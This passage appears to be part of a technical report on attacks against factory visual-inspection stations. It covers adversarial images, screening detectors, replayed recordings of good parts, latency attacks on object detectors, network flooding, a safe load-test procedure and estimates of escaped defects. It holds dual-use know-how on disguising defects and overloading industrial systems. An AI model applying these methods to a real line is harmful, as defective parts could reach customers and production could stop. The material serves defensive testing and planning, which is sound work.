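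DBSCAN, which groups similar items without labels, separated the images by SSIM with at most one out of place. K-means, another grouping method, scored a perfect 1 with all three descriptions. But two supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, scored less than 0.03 on the same data. A score of 0 means no ability to tell the images apart.

These results are very hard to reconcile. SSIM gives a single number per image. If DBSCAN finds two groups of those numbers, with only originals in one and only altered images in the other, a single cut-off separates them. Logistic regression, one of the two supervised models, only has to learn which end of the scale is which. Even if it learned this backwards, it would get a perfect score, because the scoring formula ignores direction. The contrast is therefore more likely to come from a mistake in the labels or in the calculation of the scores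 than from a weakness of supervised models. The paper doesn't explain the contrast, and these results aren't a good reason for a factory to rule out supervised screening.

The success of DBSCAN is more believable, but the task was easy. Rožanec and colleagues say that people could plainly see the alterations. A white picture has no texture, so comparing an image with it mostly measures brightness and roughness. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the standard formula for SSIM then includes this factor:

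roughness factor = 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + local variance)

On a perfectly even surface, the factor is 1. It falls to about 0.01 when each pixel is moved up or down by 77 levels, the PGD budget that Anastasiou and colleagues used on shaver parts. Moving each pixel by two levels lowers it only to 0.94, and the texture of a real part could hide much of that difference. Rožanec and colleagues leave open whether SSIM would catch such faint changes.

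### When the attacker knows about the screening

Screening appears much more effective when attacks aren't designed to evade it. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of particle-physics data, a trained detector cut the share of successful attacks to between 5% and 8%, a better result than adversarial training achieved, but the attacks targeted only the main model. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already re-examined ten detection methods and found altered images much harder to spot than the methods' inventors believed.

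In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) designed a screen to withstand attackers who know about it. A second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images made to fool both. In use, the classifier assigns the image a class, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. The researchers set the threshold so that the system rejected about 5% of unaltered images.

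The tests used three public collections of everyday pictures, not factory images. With a budget of 8 levels, 51% to 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Four older kinds of detector let 97% to 100% through when the attack targeted them. In one test without adversarial training, the verifier let 99.8% through, so this kind of screening still needs adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation. The screening adds little delay. Both networks together took at most 1.4 ms per image, though on much smaller pictures than an industrial camera takes.

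The verifier did worse on two of the collections when the attack limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. About 95% of the altered images in those two collections got past it, compared with 38% in the third. Picture size probably explains part of this gap. The limit allowed more total change than shifting every pixel by 8 levels would on the tiny pictures in the first two collections, but less on the larger pictures in the third. A screen that catches attacks under one limit may therefore miss attacks under a looser one.

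Theory also gives a reason to doubt claims of near-perfect screening. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector that is reliable at some budget can be turned into a classifier reliable at half that budget. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every image altered by up to 8 levels. Given an image altered by up to 4 levels, a computer searches everything within another 4 levels for an image that the detector accepts. It will find one, because the original is in that range. Any image it finds is within 8 levels of the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

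The search is far too slow for practical use, but it is useful for checking published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One implied 75% accuracy under attack, when the best known classifier reached 30%. The main reason for the implausible claims was that most of the developers had tested their detectors against fixed attacks and not against attacks aimed at those detectors. A factory should ask suppliers of screening software which kind of test they ran.

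Software that recognises AI-generated pictures, which a factory might use to catch a fake picture of a good part, has the same weakness. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports that five such detectors failed under changes of up to 8 levels. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that detectors of this type are highly vulnerable even to attackers who don't know how the software works.

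### Why a recorded good part gets through

Neither retraining nor screening stops an attacker who replays an unaltered recording of a good part. The recording contains no perturbation for a screen to detect, and by Tramèr's definition, a reliable detector must accept unaltered images. An adversarially trained model will also pass the recording, because the part in the picture is good. The pixels usually don't reveal a replay, so the station needs a separate check, such as randomly varying the frame width or comparing each image with a record of earlier ones.

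### Choosing between retraining, screening and neither

An attacker who can alter images on their way to the model can usually replace them too. If a recording of a good part would fool the station, a sturdier model adds little protection, because the attacker can replay the recording instead, which is easier. Retraining and screening make the most sense where replay fails, for example because each part has its own markings.

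For a classifier or object detector with plenty of labelled defects, the factory can compare the escapes that retraining causes with those it prevents. Retraining reduces the total number of escapes only if the share of parts under attack is larger than:

break-even share = extra escape rate without attack ÷ (extra escape rate without attack + reduction in escape rate under attack)

Suppose retraining raises the normal escape rate from 3.7% to 5% and lowers the rate under attack from 95% to 50%. The break-even share of time under attack is then about 2.8%, or ten days a year. A factory may accept more minor escapes to prevent one that could injure somebody, so it should weight defects by the harm they can do. It should also include the cost of any extra false rejects.

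For an anomaly detector, PatchGuard's accuracy on ordinary images is probably too low for most production lines. The few-shot method is worth trying if the station has time for it.

Screening suits a station where a worker can look at the part itself whenever the screen raises an alarm. If a screen performed as well as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's, a run of 10,000 parts with 100 defective ones would produce about 500 false alarms. If an attacker disguised all 100 defects, the worker would find 43 to 49 of them. If the screen were set to a 1% false alarm rate instead, the worker would check about 100 good parts and find 22 to 29 of the defects, which is more defects found per part checked.

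The number of alarms alone would not reliably reveal such an attack. The number of false alarms, about 500, would vary by about 22 in either direction by chance, and the attack would add only about 40. An attacker who altered every image to cause false rejects would be much easier to notice, because alarms would rise to several thousand.

A factory can reasonably leave the model unchanged if the product defects it looks for are faint, the model's accuracy is already barely sufficient, or nobody has time to check the alarms. The factory then has to rely on keeping attackers away from the images.

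## Testing the station under overload

An attacker who can't alter the images may still be able to stop the station from evaluating them in time. The station can run out of camera processing power, network capacity, industrial PC resources (processor, memory and storage), or time for the model to evaluate each image.

| Shortage | Early signs | Later signs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's processor | Slow answers to commands, ignored triggers | Missing images, lost connections, restarts |
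| Network capacity | Lost packets, requests to resend them | Images with missing blocks, then missing images |
| PC's processor, memory or storage | Lost packets on a healthy network, images waiting in memory | Discarded images, late decisions, crashes and restarts |
| Model's time per image | Slow inference on complete images | A growing queue, then late decisions for every part |

Different shortages can cause the same symptom, so the tester should count the same run of parts at five points: triggers, images the camera sent, complete images the PC received, verdicts, and verdicts that reached the PLC in time. The first count that falls short shows where to look. If complete images are missing, either the network lost packets or the PC was too busy to collect them. The network switch's count of discarded packets usually shows which one happened.

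### Lost packets and torn images

GigE Vision sends images over UDP, which doesn't guarantee delivery. Most high-end cameras can resend lost packets, but the standard doesn't require it, according to A3's *Comprehensive System Integration Optimizes Data Reliability*. Robert Eastlund of Graftek Imaging, interviewed there, calls packet loss common and usually blames a bad cable or an unsuitable network card. Brian Durand of i4 Solutions, also interviewed, says he has no trouble with it as long as the camera stays below its maximum frame rate. He connects each camera to its own port on the PC, without a switch. An engineer who sees missing blocks should therefore check the cable before suspecting an attack.

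Even a low loss rate can damage many images. If the network loses packets independently and nothing resends them:

share of complete images = (1 − packet loss rate)^(packets per image)

The camera in Peri and Wool's car, for example, sent each frame in 265 packets. At 0.1% packet loss, 77% of the images arrive intact, compared with only 7% at 1% loss. On the imagined conveyor, which carries 200 parts a minute, 0.1% loss would damage the images of about 47 parts every minute.

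Resending lost packets greatly increases the share of images that arrive whole. If the camera resends each lost packet once, and the second copy is equally likely to be lost, 99.97% of images arrive whole at 0.1% packet loss and 97% at 1%. A real flood tends to cause packet loss in bursts, which damage fewer images than the formula predicts. But the resent copies are also more likely to be lost in a burst, and resending adds traffic to a link that is already full.

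A link can be overloaded even when its average load is low. The imagined camera needs the link for only 16 ms out of every 300, about 5% of the time, but it can fill the link during those 16 ms. If another device sends data to the same PC port at a tenth of the link speed, the switch has to store about 200 kilobytes until the image has passed. A switch with less free memory discards packets. Engineers can limit the camera to half the link speed, which leaves room for other traffic and uses 16 of this station's 380 spare milliseconds. A separate port for each camera, as Durand uses, avoids sharing the link.

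The tester also has to find out what the software does with an incomplete image. If it fills the gap with black, an anomaly detector will probably reject the part. If it leaves old data in that section of the image buffer, a strip from the previous good part could cover a defect. The tester can check this by dropping the packets that carry the image of a known defect and seeing whether the part passes. The safest response is to handle the part as if no image had arrived.

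Missing frames can be harder to notice than torn ones. Andy Long of Cyth Systems, another engineer interviewed for A3's article, says GigE Vision lets users identify frame numbers, but not in an obvious way. If the station matches verdicts to parts only by order, one unnoticed missing frame causes every later verdict to be assigned to the wrong part.

### Shortages in the camera and the PC

Some cameras store a trigger that comes too soon, instead of rejecting it, until they finish the current frame, as Eric Carey of Teledyne DALSA explains in A3's article. On a belt moving at one metre per second, a stored trigger that fires 50 ms late shows the part 5 cm further on, perhaps partly out of view. The model then processes a bad image, although no image is missing from the count. The camera can also lose a frame if the PC sends a stop command before the exposure has finished.

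During a flood of requests, the camera's processor has to handle the requests as well as triggers and image transfer. Smart cameras are probably more exposed than ordinary ones because they also run the model on the same small computer. A watchdog timer, which restarts a device when its software stops responding, can turn a few seconds of overload into a longer outage.

Windows and Linux don't normally guarantee when a program on the PC will run. Giving camera drivers high priority reduces delays, but other software can still block them. If the inspection program falls behind and has no free buffer (memory set aside for an incoming image), it discards the next image.

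Storage usually runs out more slowly. Suppose the imagined station saves pictures of rejected parts only, uncompressed at two megabytes each. At a reject rate of 2.6%, as in the earlier DVQI example, it writes about 15 gigabytes a day. An attack that makes it reject every part raises this to 576 gigabytes a day and fills a 500-gigabyte disk in about 21 hours. Whether inspection continues with a full disk depends on the software, so the load test should cover that case.

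### How a queue turns a small slowdown into late verdicts

When processing takes longer than the cycle time, verdicts fall further behind with every part. For a station that processes one image at a time:

delay for part n = processing time + (n − 1) × (processing time − cycle time)

Suppose that parts arrive every 100 ms and inference slows from 60 to 130 ms. Ignoring the other steps, the first verdict takes 130 ms, and each later one takes 30 ms longer than the one before. The 46th takes 1,480 ms and the 47th takes 1,510 ms, so a gate 1.5 seconds downstream acts too late from the 47th part onwards. That part arrives less than five seconds after the slowdown begins.

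The queue also remains after the slowdown ends. If the slowdown lasts a minute, 600 parts arrive but the PC processes only about 461 of them, and the delay reaches about 14 seconds. Once inference is back to 60 ms, each part processed shortens the delay by only 40 ms, so about 310 more parts get late verdicts over the next 19 seconds or so. A station with less spare capacity recovers more slowly.

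Limiting the queue prevents this but loses images. If the PC holds at most ten images, including the one it is processing, no verdict in the example takes longer than 1.3 seconds. But at 130 ms per image, the PC can handle only 77% of the parts, so the other 23% get no verdict. The engineers must decide whether those parts fail open or fail closed. A short queue is still usually better than a long one, because a missing verdict is easier to handle correctly than a late one that moves the gate for the wrong part.

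### Images that slow the model down

A latency attack can work with a single image of ordinary size, so limits on the number or size of messages won't stop it.

Shumailov and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2021 with sponge examples, inputs that make a model use more time and energy. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these inputs often increased the time and energy language models needed about 30-fold. One raised an online translator's response time from 1 ms to 6 seconds.

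Sponge images had much less effect on vision models. Many of the intermediate values in a neural network are zero, and some specialised chips save work by skipping them. According to *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024), a sponge image makes more of those values non-zero, so the chip has less to skip. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip zeros anyway. In a later attempt to repeat the original results on image classifiers, energy use rose by at most about 3%. Newer work such as *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) targets spiking networks, a low-power design that few inspection stations are likely to use.

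In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) carried out the attack during training. Someone who controls a few of the model's updates, for example at an outside training company, can make the finished model use more energy on every image. In their simulations of a specialised chip, energy use rose by up to 57% while accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. A factory can check for a slowdown by timing the delivered model against a trusted model of the same design on the station's own hardware.

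Object detectors are more exposed. Many of them propose a large number of overlapping boxes and then remove the duplicates in a step that engineers call non-maximum suppression (NMS). This step compares boxes in pairs:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The number of pairs of boxes grows from 4,950 for 100 boxes to about 317 million for 25,200. Phantom Sponges, an attack that Shapira and colleagues published in 2023, uses one prepared pattern to add thousands of false boxes to many different images and is designed to preserve the genuine detections.

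*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler way to create the boxes. The attack raises the model's confidence that objects are present, so more boxes pass the first filter, and it concentrates on the emptier areas of the image. With a YOLOv5 detector on a Jetson NX, a small computer for running models beside a machine, the time per image rose from 23 to 230 ms. On three larger graphics processors, each image took three to six times as long. When the attack altered only a quarter of the images, the Jetson's average time per image was still 81 ms.

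Newer detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR don't need NMS. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked all three on a Jetson AGX Orin and found that the detector's own running time stayed within 1% of normal. The slowdown occurred in the tracker instead, which follows objects from one video frame to the next and has to compare every new detection with the objects it is already following. An earlier attack, SlowTrack, had overloaded a tracker behind a detector that uses NMS.

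The table compares slowdowns on Jetson computers. The perturbation budget is in brightness levels.

| Attack | What the test measured | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Detector with NMS | 10 times |
| SlowTrack | Tracker alone | 43 times |
| TrackFlood, budget of 8 | Detector and ByteTrack tracker | 1.09 to 1.47 times |
| TrackFlood, budget of 32 | Detector and tracker, worst combination | 13.5 times |

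At the smaller budget, ByteTrack still met its 33 ms deadline on every frame. The worst result came from a stress test with a much more visible change, in which the tracker missed every deadline.

A station that takes one triggered image per part usually has no tracker. But more detections can also slow other steps, such as checking each mark against a rule, cropping an image for the worker's screen or writing a database entry. Replacing the detector with one that doesn't use NMS won't protect these steps.

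### Which models have a fixed running time

The model's design largely determines how much an image can change its running time.

| Design | Running time | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a fixed image size | Nearly fixed | Its normal time |
| Anomaly detector that compares every patch with every stored feature | Nearly fixed | Its normal time |
| Object detector with NMS | Grows with the number of boxes | The most boxes that the software admits |
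| Object detector without NMS | Nearly fixed | Its normal time, but later steps can slow down |
| Network that stops early when it is confident | Depends on the image | The time for the whole network |
| Vision transformer that drops unimportant patches | Depends on the image | The time with every patch |
| Vision-language model | Grows with the length of its answer | The longest answer the software allows |

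A nearly fixed running time can still vary slightly because of heat, memory access or other programs. If a network can stop early, engineers should plan the line around its full running time. DeepSloth, an attack on such networks, removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of stopping early, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues. DeSparsify, an attack that makes vision transformers keep all their patches, increased computation by 44% to 100%.

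Stations that share a server can slow each other down. Some systems send an image to a larger model on a server when the local model is unsure. In an attack called GateDrain, altered images lowered the local model's confidence and roughly doubled the server's work. Because the server was already near capacity, its 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8. A factory whose stations share a server in this way should test them all together.

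### Whether latency attacks would work in a factory

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, a 2025 conference paper, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four published attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, under more realistic conditions and called them "just fantasy" in their current form. The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and prepared patterns stopped working on a different set of images. The researchers also concluded that NMS on a graphics processor could not use up the 100 to 500 ms that their example applications allowed.

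These results are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues, who had full knowledge of the model they attacked. An attacker who has copied the model file from the station has the same knowledge. The effect of a delay also depends on the time limit. The fast test station of Maślanka and colleagues had 63 to 86 ms per part, so a delay that is harmless in an application with a 500 ms limit could be serious there.

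The choice of processor also makes a large difference. When NMS ran on a CPU instead of a GPU, attacks on YOLOv5 could make it take up to two seconds, while attacks on YOLOv8 kept it below 500 ms. The main reason is that YOLOv5 can pass up to 25,000 boxes to NMS and YOLOv8 only 8,000, so NMS has about a tenth as many pairs to compare with YOLOv8. Gu and colleagues point out that Monteuuis and colleagues estimated these times from artificial sets of boxes and did not time every attack on every device. A factory should therefore measure its own combination of model and hardware.

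The survey also gives a formula for how much one step must slow down before a single result misses its deadline:

slowdown needed = 1 + (deadline ÷ normal total time − 1) ÷ normal share of the slowed step

The imagined conveyor allows 500 ms for each verdict. The station normally needs 120 ms, of which inference takes 23 ms, or 19%. A single verdict would be late only if inference took about 17.5 times as long as usual. A lasting slowdown of about 13 times would start a queue, because the PC would then need more than 300 ms per part. A tenfold slowdown like the one on the Jetson NX would therefore not make this station late. If the Jetson had to inspect a part every 63 ms, a slowdown of less than three times would be enough to start a queue.

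Most attackers also have more direct options than a latency attack. Someone who can alter images on the camera link can hold them back, and someone with administrator rights on the PC can stop the program. A latency attack is more useful to someone who controls only what the camera sees or what an image file contains. DetStorm, which projects patterns into a scene, reportedly delayed a driving system by up to 8.1 seconds, but a projector beside an enclosed inspection camera would be conspicuous.

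Thousands of false boxes would probably also reveal the attack. A station that looks for defects would count them as defects and reject the part. On most lines, latency attacks therefore deserve a lower priority than ordinary flooding, but every model still needs a fixed limit on how much processing it does.

### Limiting the work per image

The simplest defence is to limit the number of boxes that enter NMS. In tests by Chen and colleagues, about 24,000 boxes added roughly 200 ms. Because the time grows with the square of the number of boxes, 1,000 boxes would add less than 1 ms. Unaltered images had at most 234 boxes in the cases they list, so a limit of 1,000 would leave plenty of room.

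A limit on the number of boxes suits defect inspection particularly well. The software keeps the boxes with the highest confidence, and if a part has a thousand apparent defects, dropping any beyond that hardly matters. A station that checks whether every component is present needs more care, because false boxes might displace genuine ones.

The limit must apply before NMS. Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO versions, provides one setting that limits the boxes entering NMS and another that limits the detections leaving it. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the second setting from 300 to 10, which reduced detections under attack to between 6 and 8. Gu and colleagues note that this protects later steps but doesn't show that NMS itself ran faster. The default limit on boxes entering NMS is 30,000, more than either YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce, so it has no effect unless engineers lower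 it.

A limit on detections can discard genuine objects when images contain many of them. In the *TrackFlood* tests by Gu and colleagues, one such limit almost completely restored normal timing on street scenes but let through only 42% of the detections in unaltered images. TrackShield, a defence inside the tracker, limits how many objects the tracker compares at each stage and removes those that are likely false. Under the SlowTrack attack, it cut the tracker's time from 140 to 6 ms and the share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline from 100% to 0.7%.

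A time limit on the model is useful as a last resort, but it can leave some images without a verdict. Some detection software processes images in batches and skips the rest of a batch once time runs out. At a station that photographs each part from many angles, one slow image could leave the remaining views uninspected. The software should report a skipped view as "no valid decision", never as defect-free.

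Adversarial training can reduce the number of false boxes. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) focuses this training on the background of the image, where false objects appear most easily. On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second (from about 77 to 23 ms per image). It also lowered average precision on ordinary images. For one YOLOv5 model, it fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on everyday photographs and from 50.7 to 34.6 on street scenes with many small objects. Precision on small defects might fall similarly, so a factory should try limiting the number of boxes first.

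Filters that clean up the image are less dependable. JPEG compression removed most false detections in tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, but the attacks were not designed to get past it. When GateDrain took the filters into account, its attack defeated all 12 that it tested.

An attacker can also slow the detector without changing the image. *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* describes how a program can disturb the PC's memory to change bits in the model's NMS settings. Changing 31 bits added as much as 71.6 ms, a slowdown of about 20 times. The attacker must already be able to run software on the PC, and with that access could usually do more damage in easier ways.

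### A flooding test on a model factory

Published measurements of floods against inspection cameras are hard to find. VALU3S planned a flooding test for its inspection cell but published no result. The closest evidence is Barbason's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Louvain, *Build a control system for a mini factory to demonstrate cyber-attacks*. Barbason flooded the controller of a model factory that had a conveyor and a punching machine. The factory was a training kit, but its controller was a Revolution Pi Connect+, a small industrial computer also used on real production lines. It has a 1.2 GHz processor and one gigabyte of memory.

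The flood consisted of requests to open connections that the attacking computer never completed, and it peaked at about 20,000 packets a second. The average round-trip time for a test message to the controller rose to 11 times its normal value of about 3.5 ms, and the variation between round-trip times grew from 9 to 42 ms. Heavy traffic continued for 72 seconds after the attack stopped.

Barbason attributes the remaining traffic to full router buffers and repeated transmissions. The repeated transmissions probably explain most of it, because the controller runs Linux, which normally keeps retrying an incomplete connection for about a minute. The effects of an attack can therefore continue after the attack stops, so a factory's test has to measure when each one ends.

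The thesis also reports that 65.3% of the attack's own packets received no reply. This figure doesn't measure the loss of legitimate traffic, so it can't serve as the loss rate in the formula for complete images.

Flooding affected a more powerful machine much less. Barbason ran the same control software on a virtual machine on a university server and flooded it with up to 500,000 packets a second. Its average response time didn't rise, although responses became less regular. Flooding its remote-access service had a larger effect, and some responses took up to six seconds. An attack could therefore lock out engineers trying to help while the control software still responds.

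An industrial PC probably falls between the two machines, and many cameras have less processing power than the small controller. Barbason didn't test a camera or measure whether the conveyor or the punch acted late. A delay of 40 ms would hardly matter to the imagined conveyor, but it would take up at least half the time per part on the fastest lines. The thesis shows that a single computer can overload a small industrial controller, but each factory would have to measure the effect on its own inspection.

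### A safe load test

The tester should use a copy of the station with the same camera model, firmware, PC, software and settings. The copy must have its own network switch and no wired or wireless connection to the factory. A spare PLC can drive lamps instead of the conveyor and the gate, so a wrong signal moves nothing. If there is no spare equipment, the tester can use the real station during a planned stop, after saving its settings, unplugging it from the rest of the network and disconnecting the power to moving parts. The station's owner and supplier should agree to the test in writing.

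The test raises one load at a time, because a combined overload doesn't show which part failed first.

| Run | What the tester raises | Suggested steps |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Normal line speed |
| Line speed | Triggers per minute | 10% at a time, up to 150% of normal |
| Network load | Other traffic to the PC's camera port | 10% of link capacity at a time |
| Packet loss | Share of image packets removed | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% |
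| Requests | Connection attempts to the camera, then to the PC | Doubling from a low rate |
| PC resources | Use of processor, memory and disk, one after another | 50%, 75%, 90%, then full |
| Model time | An added delay, then images with many boxes | 10 ms at a time |
| Combination | Two loads that the station handled separately | The highest level it passed for each |

Each step has to last long enough for a slowly growing queue to become noticeable. If parts arrive every 100 ms and processing takes 101 ms, the delay grows by only 1 ms per part, and the first verdict misses a 1.5-second deadline after about 1,400 parts, or 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Five minutes per step is a reasonable minimum at this line speed. The final pass at the required load should be longer. If 3,000 parts in a row get their verdicts in time, the true rate of late verdicts is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, assuming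 that late verdicts occur independently. This takes 15 minutes on the imagined conveyor. But late verdicts often come in clusters, so the tester should repeat the run several times.

The PLC is the best place to measure delay, because it can record both the trigger and the verdict on the same clock. For each part, the tester calculates:

margin = time when the gate must act − time when the verdict has taken effect

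A negative margin means a late verdict. An average hides the few late verdicts that matter, so the record should include the median margin, the margin that 99% of parts meet or exceed, and the worst margin. Gu and colleagues also recommend recording the longest run of missed deadlines, the queue when the load ends, and the time until the system recovers. The record should also include the five counts from trigger to timely verdict, temperatures, free memory and restarts. Mixing in known defective parts at random shows whether the station still gives each verdict to the right part.

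Models often run slowly just after they start, so the tester should let the station warm up first. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues ran 20 images before timing anything and fixed the processors' clock speeds. Fixed speeds make it easier to compare two models, but the full station should be tested with its normal power settings because a PC in a closed cabinet may slow down when it gets hot.

The tester should stop immediately if test traffic appears outside the isolated network, a machine moves unexpectedly, a safety device loses contact, or a component exceeds its maker's temperature limit. The run should also end if a camera doesn't come back after a restart. Otherwise, it can end once the station exceeds the number of late or missing verdicts that the factory accepts, because increasing the load further adds little. Recording should continue until the queue is empty and the margins have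 stayed normal for five minutes.

The pass condition should specify the load, the allowed number of late or missing verdicts, and the recovery time. For example, the station might have to handle other traffic at 30% of link capacity for 15 minutes without a late verdict, and recover within one minute from a load that overwhelms it. Engineers can also use the results to set alarms in production. If verdicts first arrive late when other traffic reaches 60% of capacity, an alarm at 40% gives engineers a chance to act before verdicts are delayed.

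## Working out what an attack does to the parts and the line

Tests of the image path, the model and the timing show how often a station accepts a false image, misses a disguised defect or returns its result late. To decide which protection is worth paying for, the factory has to convert these rates into defective parts shipped, good parts wasted and hours lost.

### Five outcomes on the factory floor

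| Outcome | How an attack can cause it | What staff are likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes | False or altered images make defective parts look good | Slightly fewer rejects, or nothing until a customer complains |
| False rejects | False or altered images make good parts look defective | A full reject bin |
| Verdicts on the wrong parts | A lost image or a late verdict shifts the order | Good parts in the reject bin, but a normal number of rejects |
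| A stopped line | The station is overloaded and fails closed | The stoppage itself |
| A line running uninspected | The station is overloaded and fails open, or staff bypass it | No rejects at all |

An attacker who can only cause false rejects may still end up causing escapes. Krishnaraj and Chopade note that excessive false rejects reduce both the line's efficiency and the operators' trust in the system. A supervisor with a full reject bin and a delivery deadline may raise the threshold or bypass the station, which lets defective parts through.

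In *Verification and Validation of Camera-Based Robotic Inspection System*, Erdoğmuş and Yayan (2024) measured how strongly simple image faults affect the Otokar cell by running its software on 49 sets of faulty photographs. With the clean photographs, the software listed 343 parts that it couldn't see. With random noise in all 293 photographs, it listed seven, one or none, depending on the kind of noise. A filter that shrinks bright areas raised the number to 774, and one that leaves only outlines raised it to 818. Light noise in just 29 photographs shortened the list by about 50 parts.

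These results also show that the 4.61% average in the later article on the cell is in percentage points of all parts, which comes to about 144 extra visible parts, not 110. The average includes runs in which most photographs were clean, so it understates what an attacker who controls every image could do. However, a report with no missing parts would look odd at a cell that normally reports hundreds of them. According to Erdoğmuş and Yayan, the quality team reviews the reports and gives the final confirmation, so it could catch such an attack if it knows the normal number.

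An attacker can get a defective part accepted by making the model mistake the type or size of a defect. *Poisoning object detection models for surface defect inspection*, a study of steel inspection, tested attacks that corrupted the training data to make a model misjudge how critical a defect was, estimate its size wrongly or miss it. False labels proved a serious threat. On most of the lower part of the needle's seat, the Bosch station accepts marks of up to 28 by 28 pixels, but it accepts grinding marks of up to 40 by 30. A scratch of 35 by 29 pixels would therefore pass if the model called it a grinding mark. Testers should record changed labels and sizes as well as missed defects.

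*From Simulation to Healthcare* (Marcheschi, Pisani and Dalmiani, 2026) lists five use cases of KINAITICS, an EU project on cyberattacks with physical effects. None of them tested image injection or denial of service on factory visual inspection.

### Counting escapes and rejects

Suppose a station inspects 10,000 parts a day, of which 1% are defective. It catches 95% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. The daily numbers are:

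escapes = defective parts × (1 − detection rate)

rejects = defective parts × detection rate + good parts × false reject rate

On a normal day, 5 of the 100 defective parts escape, and the station rejects 194 parts, made up of the other 95 defective ones and 99 good ones. If an attack cuts the detection rate to 30%, escapes rise to 70 and rejects fall to 129. The 30% is an assumption. The soother model's accuracy fell to about that level under attack, but accuracy is a different measure from detection rate.

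On a normal day, about 1 in 20 boxes of 100 parts contains a defective part. Under the attack, about half do, so customers would probably notice the difference.

The factory could notice the attack sooner by counting rejects, but only over enough parts. Chance typically moves the daily count by about 14 in either direction, so a drop of 65 stands out. A single hour is too short, because the count falls only from about 8 to about 5, and roughly one normal hour in five has 5 rejects or fewer. The expected shortfall takes about ten hours to reach three times the usual variation. By then, about 28 defective parts have passed instead of 2.

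The number of parts matters more than the time. This station inspects about 4,000 parts in ten hours, while the imagined conveyor, at 200 a minute, inspects that many in 20 minutes. Both would have the same number of escapes before the drop becomes clear.

The station would also reject about 129 parts a day if the share of defective parts really fell from 1% to 0.31%. Counting the truly defective parts among the rejects doesn't separate the two explanations, because that count falls to about 30 either way. Running ten known defective parts past the camera usually would, because a healthy station should catch nine or ten of them and the attacked one about three.

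The table compares this attack with two others. In the third column, the station applies each verdict to the part after the one in the image. In the last column, the attacker makes the station reject 30% of good parts.

| Per day | Normal | Detection falls to 30% | Verdicts shifted by one part | 30% of good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts passed | 5 | 70 | 98 | 5 |
| Good parts rejected | 99 | 99 | 192 | 2,970 |
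| Total rejects | 194 | 129 | 194 | 3,065 |
| Share of rejects that are defective | 49% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The shifted verdicts do the most damage to quality but leave the reject count unchanged. Almost every defective part follows a good one, so it receives that part's "pass". The calculation assumes that defects occur at random. If a worn tool produces several bad parts in a row, the station still rejects some of them. Staff can detect the shift by opening the reject bin, which would contain almost entirely good parts.

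An attacker can also hide a fall in detection by adding 65 false rejects a day, which brings total rejects back to 194. Only about 15% of the rejects would then be defective, instead of about half. Examining a sample of rejects is therefore useful even when their number looks normal.

### When the attack rejects good parts

An attack that makes the station reject 30% of good parts is easy to notice. In ten minutes the station inspects about 70 parts and rejects about 21, instead of the usual one or two. If a worker reviews each rejected part's image for five seconds, the daily review grows from 16 minutes to more than four hours. The reject bin may fill up or the next machine may run out of parts long before the day ends.

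A smaller increase is harder to detect. If false rejects rise from 1% to 2%, the station rejects about 12 parts an hour instead of 8, including an extra 99 good parts a day. If the factory scraps them, the loss hardly matters for parts worth a few cents, but it comes to almost €50,000 a day for parts worth €500. The factory can recover most of that by re-inspecting rejects before scrapping them.

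### When no verdict arrives

If the PLC receives no verdict in time, it can fail open, fail closed or repeat the last verdict. Repeating can happen by accident if the PLC keeps reading a stored value that the industrial PC has stopped updating.

The table applies all three responses to the same station. The assumption is that a day-long overload leaves a random 23% of parts without a verdict, the same share as in the earlier limited-queue example. Here, failing closed means sending those parts to the reject bin.

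| Response | Defective parts passed | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, no overload | 5 | 99 |
| Fail open | 27 | 76 |
| Fail closed | 4 | 2,353 |
| Repeat the last verdict | 26 | 120 |

Repeating the last verdict is usually the worst choice. About 98% of verdicts are "pass", so this approach lets through nearly as many defective parts as failing open, and it also rejects more good ones. It makes the failure harder to notice, because the log may show a verdict for every part. If the PC crashes completely, the line passes or rejects every part without inspection, depending on the last verdict, until somebody notices.

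If the line fails open, the factory can limit the harm by marking or separating the parts that passed without a verdict, so that someone can inspect them before they leave the building.

If the line fails closed and parts without a verdict go into the same bin as real rejects, staff have to re-inspect everything or scrap thousands of good parts. A separate holding lane keeps the two groups apart, but it can fill up. Stopping the line avoids the sorting but can spoil work in progress, such as biscuits still in an oven.

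A factory can combine these responses. For example, the PLC could divert each part that has no verdict and stop the line if ten in a row have none. This prevents one lost image from stopping the line and limits how long the line can run without inspection.

Manual inspection is another fallback, but it may be slower. Krishnaraj and Chopade report that automation at Bosch reduced the cycle time by 27.3% compared with manual inspection. Returning to manual inspection would make each needle take about 38% longer. If inspection sets the pace of the line, output would fall by about 27%.

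### Whether workers would catch a false verdict

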